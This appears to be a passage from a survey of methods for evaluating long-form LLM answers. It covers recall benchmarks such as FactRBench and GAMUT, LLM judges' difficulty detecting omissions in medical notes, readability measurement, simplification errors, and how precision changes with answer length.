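*VERIFACT* comes with a benchmark, FactRBench, that measures precision and recall together. Earlier scores such as F1@K assumed that every question called for the same number of facts. Liu and colleagues instead made a separate list of reference facts for each of 1,096 questions, using two sources:

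- **Chatbot questions (649).** Users had put these questions to chatbots, so no human answers existed. Four strong models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B) answered each one. VeriFact split the answers into facts and checked them, and the supported facts became the list.
- **Forum questions (447).** People had asked these on Reddit forums for science, history, engineering and economics after January 2024. The list came from the facts in at least two replies, each with more than 35 upvotes.

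The lists have a reported average of 71 facts for the chatbot questions and 64 for the forum questions. Liu and colleagues measured precision against web pages and recall against these lists. The table shows results, as percentages, for six of the twelve models they tested. An asterisk marks a recall score that may be too high because the model or a closely related one helped to write the list.

| Model | Chatbot questions: precision | Chatbot questions: recall | Forum questions: precision | Forum questions: recall |
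|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 77.1* | 80.7 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.5 | 70.7* | 79.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.3 | 69.4* | 75.4 | 15.9 |
| Mistral 123B | 85.2 | 67.3 | 77.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 85.1 | 62.8 | 79.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.3 | 54.3 | 55.4 | 12.7 |

Mistral 123B and Qwen2.5 32B had almost the same precision on the chatbot questions, but Mistral covered more of the reference facts, which precision alone would not have shown.

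Recall on the forum questions is about a quarter of what it is on the chatbot questions. Liu and colleagues think this is because human answers vary more than LLM answers. If so, recall partly measures how much an answer resembles the texts used to make the list. Models tend to include the same facts as other models, which raises their recall on the chatbot questions. Forum replies probably also contain unnecessary asides, and leaving these out lowers an answer's recall. An answer with 17% recall may therefore have given readers more than a sixth of what they needed.

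One example shows the value of measuring recall and a weakness of counting all facts equally. A user asked why English was not the official language of the United States even though every official document is in English. (A presidential order made it official in 2025.) Llama 3.1 70B answered that English was the most widely spoken language but that the country had no official language at the federal level. Every fact was correct, so precision was 100%, but the answer gave no reason, such as the concern in the reference facts that an official language could exclude immigrants. Recall was 33.7%, which is low but still gives a third of the credit to an answer that didn't explain why.

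The lists also limit which questions the benchmark can include. Liu and colleagues removed questions with many acceptable answers, such as one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because no list of facts for them could be complete.

### Giving important facts more weight

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, weight each reference fact by its importance. They retrieve documents about a question, have an LLM extract facts from them and merge duplicates. An LLM judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance, which is how directly it helps to answer the question, and for salience, which is how central it is to the topic. The importance of a fact f is

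imp(f) = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

where r is the relevance rating, s is the salience rating, and α and β set how much each one counts. Weighted recall is the total importance of the facts an answer covers divided by the total importance of all the facts:

weighted recall = Σ imp(f) × [f is covered] / Σ imp(f)

Suppose the question is why Venus is hotter than Mercury, and α and β are both 1. The fact that a thick atmosphere traps heat gets two 5s, so its importance is 2. The surface temperature of Venus gets two 3s, so its importance is 1. The origin of the planet's name gets two 1s, so its importance is 0. An answer that mentions only the atmosphere has a plain recall of 1/3 (33%) and a weighted recall of 2/3 (67%).

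The salience and relevance ratings probably overlap. The prompt defines salience as how important a fact is for answering the question compared with the other facts listed, which is close to the definition of relevance.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of questions. The table gives the range of their scores with all facts weighted equally.

| Questions | Average number of reference facts | Precision | Recall |
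|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies of 183 people | 11.4 | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| LongFact (200 questions on many topics) | 7.4 | 29–39% | 30–44% |
| LongForm (200 questions made from web documents) | 10.2 | 20–33% | 4–9% |

Jafari and colleagues conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This is true of the biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision.

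The low scores are probably misleading. FActScore measured a precision of 58% for ChatGPT on biographies in 2023, and a newer model such as GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be right only 13% of the time. In Jafari and colleagues' results, the largest group of claims for every model was neither supported nor contradicted by the retrieved documents. The documents probably covered too little, which would also distort recall because the reference facts come from the same documents.

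Models covered a larger share of the list when it contained only the one or few most important facts than when it contained all the facts the question called for. They were reasonably good at including the main point and worse at including the rest.

### Open sets and ordered steps

A weighted list still treats each fact as a separate item that an answer either contains or lacks. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where this fails. If someone asks which traditional dishes use an ingredient, two answers can name entirely different dishes and be equally good, but a fixed list would mark both as incomplete. If someone asks how an object reached its modern form, an answer can include every milestone and still be wrong because they are in the wrong order.

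Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, built a benchmark called GAMUT around this problem. For each question they first write a structured description of a good answer, which they call a meta-rubric. Each item in it belongs to one of five types:

| Type | What the answer has to do | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | State one fact | What the object in a photo is | One |
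| Strict list | Give every item | The core ingredients of a dish | One per item |
| Flexible list | Give enough items, whichever they are | Dishes that use an ingredient | One or two for a minimum number, plus extra credit |
| Process | Give steps in order | How an object reached its modern form | One per step, plus one or two for the order |
| Relationship | Connect or contrast things | Why a lead glaze runs during firing | One for the related thing, plus one per aspect |

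A list or process can also contain a meta-insight, a general pattern that no single item shows. For example, cooks may prepare a dish with several kinds of meat but always include a red meat.

Every item also has one of three levels of importance. Answer-Critical content has to be in a correct answer, Valuable content makes the answer clearly better, and Context is helpful background.

A judge who had to weigh the whole meta-rubric at once would probably be inconsistent, so fixed rules turn it into a checklist. For example, a flexible list of seven dishes rated Answer-Critical becomes one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which lists all seven, plus a Valuable check for each dish. An answer that names two of the dishes meets the main requirement, and naming more earns extra credit. Naming a dish that is not on the list does not affect the score, even if it would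 have been a good answer. Longer lists get a few higher thresholds, such as "at least 5" and "all 12", instead of a check for every item.

For a process, the order check applies only to the steps the answer mentions, because separate checks cover missing steps. An answer that names two of five steps can still pass the order check.

An LLM judge then gives one of four verdicts on each check. The answer meets it, partially meets it, misses it or contradicts it. An answer that gives the right genus of a plant but not the species partially meets a check that asks for the species, and an answer with the wrong genus contradicts it. The score for one level of importance is

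s = (M + 0.5 × P − 2 × C) / (M + P + S + 2 × C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks that the answer meets, partially meets, misses and contradicts. Suppose there are six checks, and an answer meets three, partially meets one, misses one and contradicts one. Its score is (3 + 0.5 − 2) / (3 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 1.5/7, or 21%. If the writer had left out the false statement, the answer would have missed two checks and contradicted none, and the score would be 3.5/6, or 58%. A wrong answer therefore costs much more than silence.

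The overall score combines the three levels:

GAMUT score = 0.6 × s(Answer-Critical) + 0.3 × s(Valuable) + 0.1 × s(Context)

The score ranges from −100% to 100%. An answer that meets every Answer-Critical check and misses everything else gets 60%, which Chen and colleagues regard as roughly a pass. The fixed weights stop a long list of background checks from outweighing a few essential ones.

The benchmark has 1,813 questions. Each comes with a photo, most often from smart glasses, and asks about something in view, such as how a baker gets the layers in a flaky pastry. Gemini 3.1 Pro proposed the questions, and annotators accepted, revised or discarded them. The model also searched the web and drafted the rubrics. A small in-house team corrected the drafts because ordinary annotators could not improve on them. Rubrics have 15 checks on average, and 98% of them include something other than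 simple facts, most often a flexible list (86%).

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models. These are the results for five of them, in percent, with the last two columns showing the share of checks with each verdict:

| Model | GAMUT score | Score without the photo | Checks missed | Checks contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 73.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 59.9 | 38.6 | 2.6 |
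| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 17.7 | 68.3 | 8.3 |

The best score was 58.7%, and every model left out far more than it got wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest checks but missed more of them than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, so it may have been more cautious.

Chen and colleagues got the scores without photos by rewording the questions to name the object. The gains ranged from 7 points for Claude Opus 4.8 to 22 for GPT-4o, though the paper describes them as roughly the same for all models. The gap between these two models shrank from 19 points to 3, so most of it came from a difference in how well they recognized what was in the photo. For text answers, the scores without photos are a better measure of completeness.

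The choice of judge made little difference to the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, and their scores differed by less than 2 points. A smaller judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, gave scores 4 to 11 points higher but ranked the models in nearly the same order. The comparison included only LLM judges, so it doesn't show how well they agree with people. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the rubrics and ranked first. Changing the judge can't rule out that its answers scored higher because it helped write the rubrics.

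### Why omissions are harder to detect than errors

A checklist tells a judge what to look for, but many LLM judges get only a source document, a text and an instruction to look for problems. In medicine, where LLMs now draft notes and summaries for doctors, these judges often miss omissions, the most common problem. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations in 147 machine-written summaries of patient records. A judge can check a hallucinated statement against the record, but to find an omission it has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and work out which of them the summary lacks.

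Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how much harder it is for an LLM judge to detect a missing fact than an added or altered one. They took notes on medical consultations that they had checked against the transcripts, and made copies with a single error each. The copy lacked a fact in 293 pairs and had an added or altered fact, which they call a commission, in the other 202. The judge scored both notes in each pair, and the researchers calculated the share of pairs in which the flawed copy scored lower, counting each tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

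They tried eight designs, varying whether the judge had to check for missing information as well as false statements, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times. Four of the designs show the pattern:

| What the judge checked | Output | Times asked | Added or altered facts | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Yes or no | Once | 0.88 | 0.50 |
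| False statements and missing information | Yes or no | Once | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| False statements and missing information | Score | Once | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| False statements and missing information | Score | Eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 |

The first judge's 0.50 is unsurprising because it was not told to look for missing information. Judges given that instruction still did only slightly better than chance on omissions. Across all eight designs, scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones. A judge from a different model family showed the same gap.

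In practice a judge sees only one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. The judge in the second row flagged 40% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the correct ones, so its warnings were little use. Fox and colleagues explain that a model asked "is anything missing?" has no specific text to check, because the missing fact isn't in the note. People may not share this weakness. In another study, doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of both the omissions and the errors.

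Rewording the prompt, asking several times and using software to optimize the prompt did not solve the problem. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first and then check whether the note contained each one, as in the nugget method. A pipeline that works this way caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods still missed most of the notes with omissions. They failed when a fact missing from one section appeared in another, for example when the examination section left out a finding that the conclusion mentioned.

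Fox and colleagues also found problems with the two usual sources for a list, an expert's text and a model's judgment of what matters. They compared 98 reference notes by clinicians with the transcripts of the same consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes averaged 10.7 such discrepancies in one collection, where more than half were missing facts, and 7.1 in the other. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details, their agreement was low, with a kappa of only 0.18. Kappa rose to 0.66 with written criteria and a different pair of models, so at least some of the disagreement probably came from the lack of a shared definition of importance.

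Lin and colleagues base their measure of importance on what clinicians included in past summaries. They took the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in total, and used an LLM to label whether the clinician's summary of each stay reflected each sentence. They then trained a smaller model on these labels to predict which sentences a clinician would include. For a new machine-written summary, the smaller model picks the 100 most important sentences in the record, and an LLM checks which of them the summary doesn't cover.

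To test the method, two doctors reviewed the top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. The method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one doctor confirmed, compared with 3.3 when an LLM judged importance instead. Because the model learns only from what clinicians included, it will treat important information as unimportant if they routinely leave it out.

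## How ease of understanding is measured

An answer can contain every fact on a judge's checklist and still be too hard for the person who asked to understand. In Xu and colleagues' study, experts based more of their choices on ease of understanding than on any other aspect. Researchers measure it by applying a formula to the text, asking people or LLMs how hard the text is, or testing what readers know after reading it.

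### Readability formulas

A readability formula estimates difficulty from things a program can count, mostly the lengths of words and sentences. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which gives a US school grade. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Biased Oracle*, state it as

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A passage of 100 words, 5 sentences and 150 syllables has 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. Its Flesch–Kincaid grade is 7.8 + 17.7 − 15.59 = 9.9, so a student near the end of ninth grade, aged about 15, should be able to read it. Splitting every sentence in two, without changing a word, would lower the grade to 6.0.

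The numbers in the formula come from reading tests. Researchers chose them so that the result would predict how well people answered questions about a passage. Long words are often rare and long sentences are often complicated, so this works tolerably for ordinary school texts. It fails when the short words are technical terms. Take a true sentence about stock options:

> The put is in the money if the spot is less than the strike.

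A sentence about put options with 14 words and 15 syllables gets a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 2.5, suitable for a child of about eight. Most adults could not follow it, because they would need to know that a put is a right to sell shares at a fixed price (the strike), and that the right is worth using when the market price (the spot) is lower. The formula also ignores word order, so shuffling the words into nonsense would not change the grade.

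Formulas can also rate a clear text as hard to read. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) gives the example of a summary about a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers gave it 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, but most formulas put it at college level or above. The long medical terms raised the grade, and the formulas did not account for the explanation that the syndrome is "a very serious lung disease". Across 60 summaries of scientific papers, Flesch-Kincaid grades had a correlation of only 0.16 with people's ratings. The Dale-Chall score, which counts words missing from a list of familiar ones, had the highest correlation of the eight formulas, at 0.37.

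Formulas are still the standard tool for measuring readability. Grossman and Chen (2026), in *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment*, searched for papers from 2025 that had measured it and found 337 that used formulas and nine that used language models of any kind.

Readability formulas can score a very short summary of a scientific paper as harder to read than the paper's abstract. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Not too long do read*, collected 35,626 summaries, mostly a single sentence, that researchers had written about papers in their own bibliographies. They gave five open models the same papers' abstracts, along with five examples and a target length. The human summaries had an average Flesch-Kincaid grade of 15.3 and the abstracts 16.2, while the models' averages ranged from 18.1 (Llama 4) to 23.8 (gpt-oss). Six other formulas also scored the models' summaries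 as harder than the abstracts, except that Llama 4's summaries were slightly easier on the Dale-Chall score (13.54 against 13.65).

Lyu and Ke suspect that the models rely too much on specialist jargon. The sentences that gpt-oss wrote were also longer, averaging 38 words compared with 22 in the human summaries, and by the formula this accounts for about six of its 8.5 extra grade levels. Nobody tested whether readers found the summaries harder to understand.

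Readers have also preferred texts that formulas scored as harder. Zhou, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Styles and Reader Preferences of LLM- and Human-authored COVID-19 Information Explanations*, showed 99 people pairs of articles correcting the same false claim about COVID-19, one by a professional fact-checker and one by an LLM. The articles were similar in length, and the readers did not know that an LLM had written any of them. About 62% preferred the LLM's article for clarity, although the LLM articles as a group had scored as more complex. Readers mentioned the focused structure and neutral tone, which the formulas do not measure.

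### Asking people to judge: ELI-Why

To judge whether a term needs explaining, a person has to decide whom the text is for. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) built *ELI-WHY* around this question. They had GPT-4 write about 30,000 "why" questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall, and removed duplicates and overly specialized ones, which left 13,392. They then told GPT-4 to answer each question three times, once each for adults whose highest education was elementary school, high school and graduate school.

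In the first user study, people played the role of a teacher. They read an answer to one of 400 questions, without knowing its intended audience, and chose whether it suited elementary, high school or graduate level. Three people judged each answer, and the majority choice matched the intended level about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. People thought most answers suited high school, and mistook a few elementary answers for graduate ones.

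For comparison, the researchers searched the web for answers to 40 of the questions. They took elementary-level answers from the Explain Like I'm Five forum, high school answers from blogs and general websites, and graduate-level answers from research papers. These answers matched their intended level 79% of the time.

In the second study, adults with an elementary, high school or graduate education judged answers for themselves. Those with a graduate education had studied physics or psychology. Each participant read a randomly chosen version of an answer and said whether it introduced a concept they did not know. If it did not, they received a harder version. If it did, they said whether the new concept connected to something they already knew. The answer counted as informative if it did, and otherwise they received an easier version.

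An answer can be too technical or too basic for its reader. If a reader with high school physics asks why the sky is blue, an answer that mentions a "solar zenith angle" without defining it is too technical for them to use. An explanation that sunlight sometimes hits little bits of air and scatters is too basic, because they already know that.

The answers from the web were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. GPT-4 did worst with physics graduates, who found the answers it wrote for their level informative for only 19% of the questions. The researchers used only GPT-4 answers that the first group of judges had placed at the right level, so the comparison, if anything, favored GPT-4.

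Readability formulas showed a similar pattern on the full set of questions. GPT-4's answers averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary readers and 8.5 for graduates, and used a higher proportion of uncommon words for graduates. Average scores on the Flesch reading-ease scale, where higher means easier, were 54, 46 and 35 from the elementary to the graduate group. Individual answers varied so much that the three groups overlapped, mostly between high school and college level. Answers from a small DeepSeek model scored almost the same for every audience.

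The results come from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may adjust better. The researchers also chose the web answers themselves, from sources that differ sharply in level, which probably helped those answers match the intended level. The second study measured more than ease of understanding, because an answer fails if it tells the reader nothing new, even if the reader understands it fully.

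### Asking an LLM to judge

LLMs can give ratings similar to people's at a much lower cost. Cachola and colleagues asked five open models to rate reading ease from 1 to 5 for an adult reader, and told them not to use a formula. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.45 to 0.56, higher than any formula's did.

This advantage doesn't hold everywhere. Grossman and Chen tested ten open models on 14 datasets in six languages. Asking a model for a single number beat the best formula on only six of the datasets, and the two approaches were equally accurate on average. Grossman and Chen then made three changes:

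1. They gave the model the same scale, with definitions, that the human raters had used, where one existed.
2. They used the model's probabilities instead of its final choice. If a model gives a 60% probability to level 3 and 40% to level 4, the score is 3.4. This separates two texts that would otherwise both get a 3.
3. They averaged the result with a formula's score, giving the LLM more weight when it reported more confidence.

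The combination beat the best formula on all 14 datasets. Its average agreement with the human labels was 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the formulas and for the simple prompt. These averages mix correlations with the share of pairs ranked correctly. Word and sentence lengths evidently contain some information that is missing from the LLM's rating.

In September 2026, *Assessing Readability with LLMs* (Thieffry and Martinc, 2026) set a harder task: assigning each text to an exact level, such as a school grade. It tested five open models on three English collections and one Slovenian one. Models trained to reason before answering did better when they could do so, with an average gain in correlation of 0.14. Telling other models to write out an analysis first had almost no effect. Giving one labeled example per level helped, but adding more did not improve the ranking of texts.

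The table compares the paper's best setup, a small Qwen model with reasoning and one example per level, to the best formula for each collection. The figures are rank correlations with the official levels.

| Texts | Levels | LLM | Best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsela: articles rewritten for US grades 2 to 12 | 11 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| OneStopEnglish: articles rewritten for learners of English | 3 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
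| WeeBit: texts for ages 7 to 16 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Slovenian school textbooks | 13 | 0.75 | 0.44 |

The best formula for the English collections was the average number of words per sentence. Its score of 0.95 on Newsela is weak evidence about readability in general, because the people who rewrote those articles for lower grades did so largely by shortening the sentences. The LLM was most useful for the Slovenian textbooks, where all the formulas were weak. It seldom predicted the exact level on any collection. It was also unstable, as two runs of the same setup on different hardware gave different results for 23% of the 567 texts.

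Scores that match official reading levels also may not match readers' experience. For *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods*, Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 638 adults reading news articles. Each paragraph existed in an original version and one that language teachers had simplified. Native speakers read the simplified versions about 12 milliseconds per word faster, and other readers about 32 milliseconds faster. The researchers then tested whether 20 scoring methods could predict where readers would save time. Formulas, commercial tools and leading LLMs all predicted this poorly. Simple properties of the words did better, especially how unexpected each word was after the ones before it. A plausible rating may therefore have little to do with a reader's effort. Reading speed doesn't measure understanding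 either, since a reader can read a passage quickly and misunderstand it.

### A weaker model as the reader

Jiang, Shi and Luo (2025), in *JRE-L*, first tried asking an LLM how readable a popular science article was. They found that it gave similar ratings to two articles when only one of them explained the term "paper-based microfluidic diagnostic test". The LLM probably knew the term already, so the missing explanation caused it no trouble. Their solution was to have a much smaller model read the article and to judge what it had understood. The method works in a loop:

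1. A "journalist" model writes an article for the public from a scientific paper.
2. A small "reader" model takes notes that explain the article's key terms.
3. An "editor" model checks whether the notes are correct and complete, and suggests changes to the article.
4. The journalist revises the article, and the loop starts again.

If the notes on a term are vague or wrong, the article probably explains the term badly. The editor's suggestions therefore address particular gaps, which is more useful to a writer than a grade.

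Four people with postgraduate training rated articles about 20 papers on a scale of 1 to 5. For papers outside the raters' own field, the loop's articles scored 3.65 for readability and GPT-4's scored 3.40. GPT-4's scored slightly higher for information conveyed (3.55 to 3.40) and authenticity (3.70 to 3.55). The differences are small, and four raters are too few to confirm them.

There is little evidence that the reader has to be a weak model. Removing the reading step made the articles score as harder to read on readability formulas, but replacing the small reader with one about four times the size hardly changed the scores. The reader's instructions also let it explain a term from its own knowledge if the article did not, which could hide the gaps it is meant to reveal.

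### Testing what readers have learned

The most direct method is to have people read a text and then answer questions about it. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment described here. The Google researchers randomly assigned 4,563 people to read short texts in their original form, in a version simplified by a Gemini model, or in both. Each text came with two multiple-choice questions with five options each, and people with a background in the subject could not take part.

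Readers of the original texts answered 44.3% of the questions correctly, and readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2%, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). The gain was largest for medical research articles, at 14.6 points, and smaller for finance (5.5), aerospace and computing (3.8) and law (3.5). A second set of readers, who could not look back at the text while answering, scored lower overall but gained about as much from simplification.

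Readers also felt more confident and found the task easier, even in subject areas where their scores barely changed, so the researchers warn against treating confidence as a sign of comprehension. The participants were paid survey takers with no personal reason to learn the material, which probably lowered all the scores. Someone trying to understand their own diagnosis might gain more or less than they did.

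*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares expert-written summaries with personalized ones. Fifty adults without medical training each read six summaries of medical reviews. Three were plain-language summaries by the reviews' authors or editors. For the other three, the participant first asked a GPT-5.2 chatbot at least three questions, and the model then wrote a summary tailored to those questions. Participants averaged 9.03 out of 12 on the comprehension questions with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the personalized ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalized summaries and 13 did worse.

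The chatbot condition always came second and gave people a conversation about the topic as well as a summary, so personalization may not explain the result. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier crowdsourced study in which readers understood human-written summaries better than LLM-written ones, even though they rated the two about equally.

Their own data showed the same gap between ratings and understanding. Participants rated each summary on nine qualities, including simplicity, and none of the ratings had a correlation above 0.08 with comprehension. If this holds more widely, researchers can't tell whether readers understood a text just by asking them how clear it was.

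Three other studies fit this mixed picture:

- **Science summaries.** In *From Complexity to Clarity* (2024), people who read simple GPT-written summaries understood the research better than people who read more complex texts from the journal PNAS (t = 5.80). The largest difference (t = 8.34) was in how accurately they summarized it in their own words, as judged by LLMs. These t values show that the differences are very unlikely to be chance, not how large they are.
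- **Court opinions.** In *Translating Legalese* (2023), people who read GPT-4's summaries were more likely to identify the court's decision than people who read summaries from the legal website Justia.
- **Medical papers.** *Paper Plain* (2022) tested a reading tool that adds simple summaries to medical papers. Readers answered 3.67 of 7 questions correctly with the tool and 3.50 with an ordinary PDF. The tool made reading easier without a clear gain in understanding. One participant scored only 2, which suggests that the simple summaries did not contain enough to answer many of the questions.

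One weakness of comprehension tests is that someone has to choose the questions. Chan and colleagues had three medical annotators pick the best questions from a list, and the annotators' choices overlapped by only 41%. A text also scores well if it explains the facts the questions cover, even if it explains the rest poorly.

### Easy for whom?

Ease scores depend on the reader, and the evidence suggests that simple versions mostly help people who are new to a subject. *Know Your Audience (2024)* compared simple and complex machine-written summaries of scientific papers. The table shows how much better the simplest version scored than the most complex one (d, where 0 means no difference), by readers' familiarity with the topic.

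| Familiarity with the topic (1 is lowest) | Reading ease | Understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.05 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.09 | −0.27 |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically reliable. Readers who knew the topic did not benefit measurably from the simple version, just as physics graduates in ELI-Why got little from GPT-4's answers. An average over all readers would hide this and depend mostly on how many novices were in the sample.

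Education had a similar effect in *Translating Legalese*, where people who had not attended college were especially likely to find GPT-4's summaries clearer. But Chan and colleagues found that neither education nor health literacy predicted who benefited from a personalized summary. Their study had 50 people, so it could have detected only a strong relationship.

LLMs adjust their explanations to a stated reader, at least as measured by readability formulas. Yao and colleagues asked two models to explain a diagnosis to imaginary patients. Claude 3.7's explanations averaged grade 6.8 for patients with a high school education or less and 12.1 for patients with a medical degree. GPT-4o's ranged from 8.3 to 11.2. Over all patients, the explanations were at roughly grades 9 to 13, while public health guidance recommends grades 6 to 8. Chatbot users usually don't mention their education, so the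 model has to guess it.

### What simplifying can cost

Replacing a technical term with an everyday phrase can make a statement vaguer or false. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), scientists and engineers from other fields found the LLM's version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. But the LLM had replaced terms such as "NP-hard" with general paraphrases. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a certain large class, and a phrase like "very difficult" loses that meaning.

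The simplified text with the greatest gain in Guidroz and colleagues' experiment contains a subtler error. It describes a lung disease that combines scarring with emphysema. The original calls the disease "increasingly recognized", but the simplified version says it is "becoming more common", which does not follow because doctors may only be diagnosing it more often. The simplified version also explains what happens to the lungs, and the share of readers who correctly answered a question about this rose by 38 points. The rewrite may still have misinformed readers about whether the disease is becoming more common, and a comprehension test would detect this only if it included a question about it.

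Explanations are a further source of error because they add claims that the original did not contain. Chan and colleagues checked these claims separately from those that restated the source. When GPT-5.2 wrote a summary for a general reader, the source supported 98% of the restated claims, but medical literature confirmed only 64% of the added explanations. When the model also received a profile of the reader, the figures fell to 95% and 51%. Many of the unconfirmed explanations may be correct, because the checker looked at only five short passages per claim. Still, the confirmed share fell with a reader profile for all five models tested, which suggests that adapting a text to its reader makes it somewhat less accurate.

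Guidroz and colleagues tried to control such errors while developing their simplifier. An LLM split each original text into claims, looked for each one in the simplified version, and gave 2 penalty points for a missing claim or lost nuance and 4 for a false addition. The researchers set these penalties by their own judgment of how serious each error is. They subtracted a tenth of the total from a readability rating between 1 and 10, then kept the instructions that scored best. Each false addition therefore lowers the score by 0.4 points, so a version rated one point more readable scores higher even if it contains two more false statements. On some questions, readers of the simplified texts did worse than readers of the originals, and the researchers could not tell whether this was due to chance or distorted information.

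## When completeness and factuality conflict, and when they do not

Adding material to an answer can fill a gap or introduce a mistake. Chan and colleagues' summaries did both by adding explanations that were useful to readers but often unconfirmed by medical literature. How much the extra material reduces accuracy depends on the model, the question and the material's source.

### One model at five lengths

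Zhao and colleagues, who built the BAFE checker, had GPT-4o write about 183 people and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. The prompts for each subject differed only in the requested length, which was around 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words. Precision on the biographies fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. On the other subjects, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

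The longer answers still contained far more true statements. Suppose a 100-word biography makes 10 claims and a 500-word one makes 50. At the measured precision, the short biography has about 9.5 true claims and 0.5 false ones, and the long one has about 45 true and 5 false. Roughly nine in ten of the extra claims are true. Zhao and colleagues did not measure recall, but it almost certainly rose.

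### Why precision fell

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible explanations on the biographies:

- Error propagation: one mistake leads the model to make others.
- Long context: the more text the model has already written, the harder it is for it to stay accurate.
- Facts exhaustion: the model starts with the facts it knows best and, if it has to keep writing, adds details it is less sure of.

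To test for error propagation, they turned each biography into a series of zeros and ones, with 0 for a supported claim and 1 for an unsupported one. They then calculated the autocorrelation, which shows whether an error at one position makes an error k positions later more likely:

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

Here x_t is the value at position t and x̄ is the average of the series. If errors kept causing more errors, r_k would stay above zero for many values of k. Instead, r_k was about 0.1 for neighboring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Neighboring claims often come from the same sentence, so the 0.1 may partly reflect single bad sentences that the checker split into two claims.

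They also planted an error in the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue from the altered sentence. In their example, Harrison Ford's date of birth changes from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943. The table shows the precision of each part.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
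| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted errors had almost no effect on the rest of the text, but they were mild. Most claims in the altered sentences were still true, and a wrong birthday has few consequences for the rest of a life story. A wrong profession might have a larger effect.

To test the effect of long context, the researchers had GPT-4o write two sections about a person and scored only the second, which was always 200 words about the person's career. The first section covered early life or personal life and varied in length. Its length made no real difference to the precision of the career section, which was 92.5% after about 100 words on early life and 92.3% after about 400. With personal life as the first section, precision was 92.5% after about 150 words and 92.8% after about 450.

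The test for facts exhaustion compared 400-word answers on one topic with 400-word answers on two. GPT-4o wrote one answer on a person's early life and another on their career. It also wrote two answers that covered both topics, with 200 words on each topic and the order switched, so both versions had 400 words on each topic in total. Precision was 86.0% with one topic per answer and 88.3% with two. For early life and personal life, the figures were 82.5% and 85.4%. The gain was similar for personal life and career.

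This is the main reason Zhao and colleagues settled on facts exhaustion. The answers were equally long, so neither error propagation nor long context predicts a difference between them.

BAFE counts a claim as an error if it finds no support for it. The details a model adds last are probably the most obscure and the hardest to find evidence for, so some of the "errors" in longer answers may be true. This somewhat weakens the case that completeness and factuality conflict.

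One of the researchers' examples also fits the explanation badly. GPT-4o's 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly said he became Chief Justice of the Andhra Pradesh High Court in 2009, though its 100-word biography had said he held the post from February 2010. The model gave a different date for the appointment rather than running out of facts about it.

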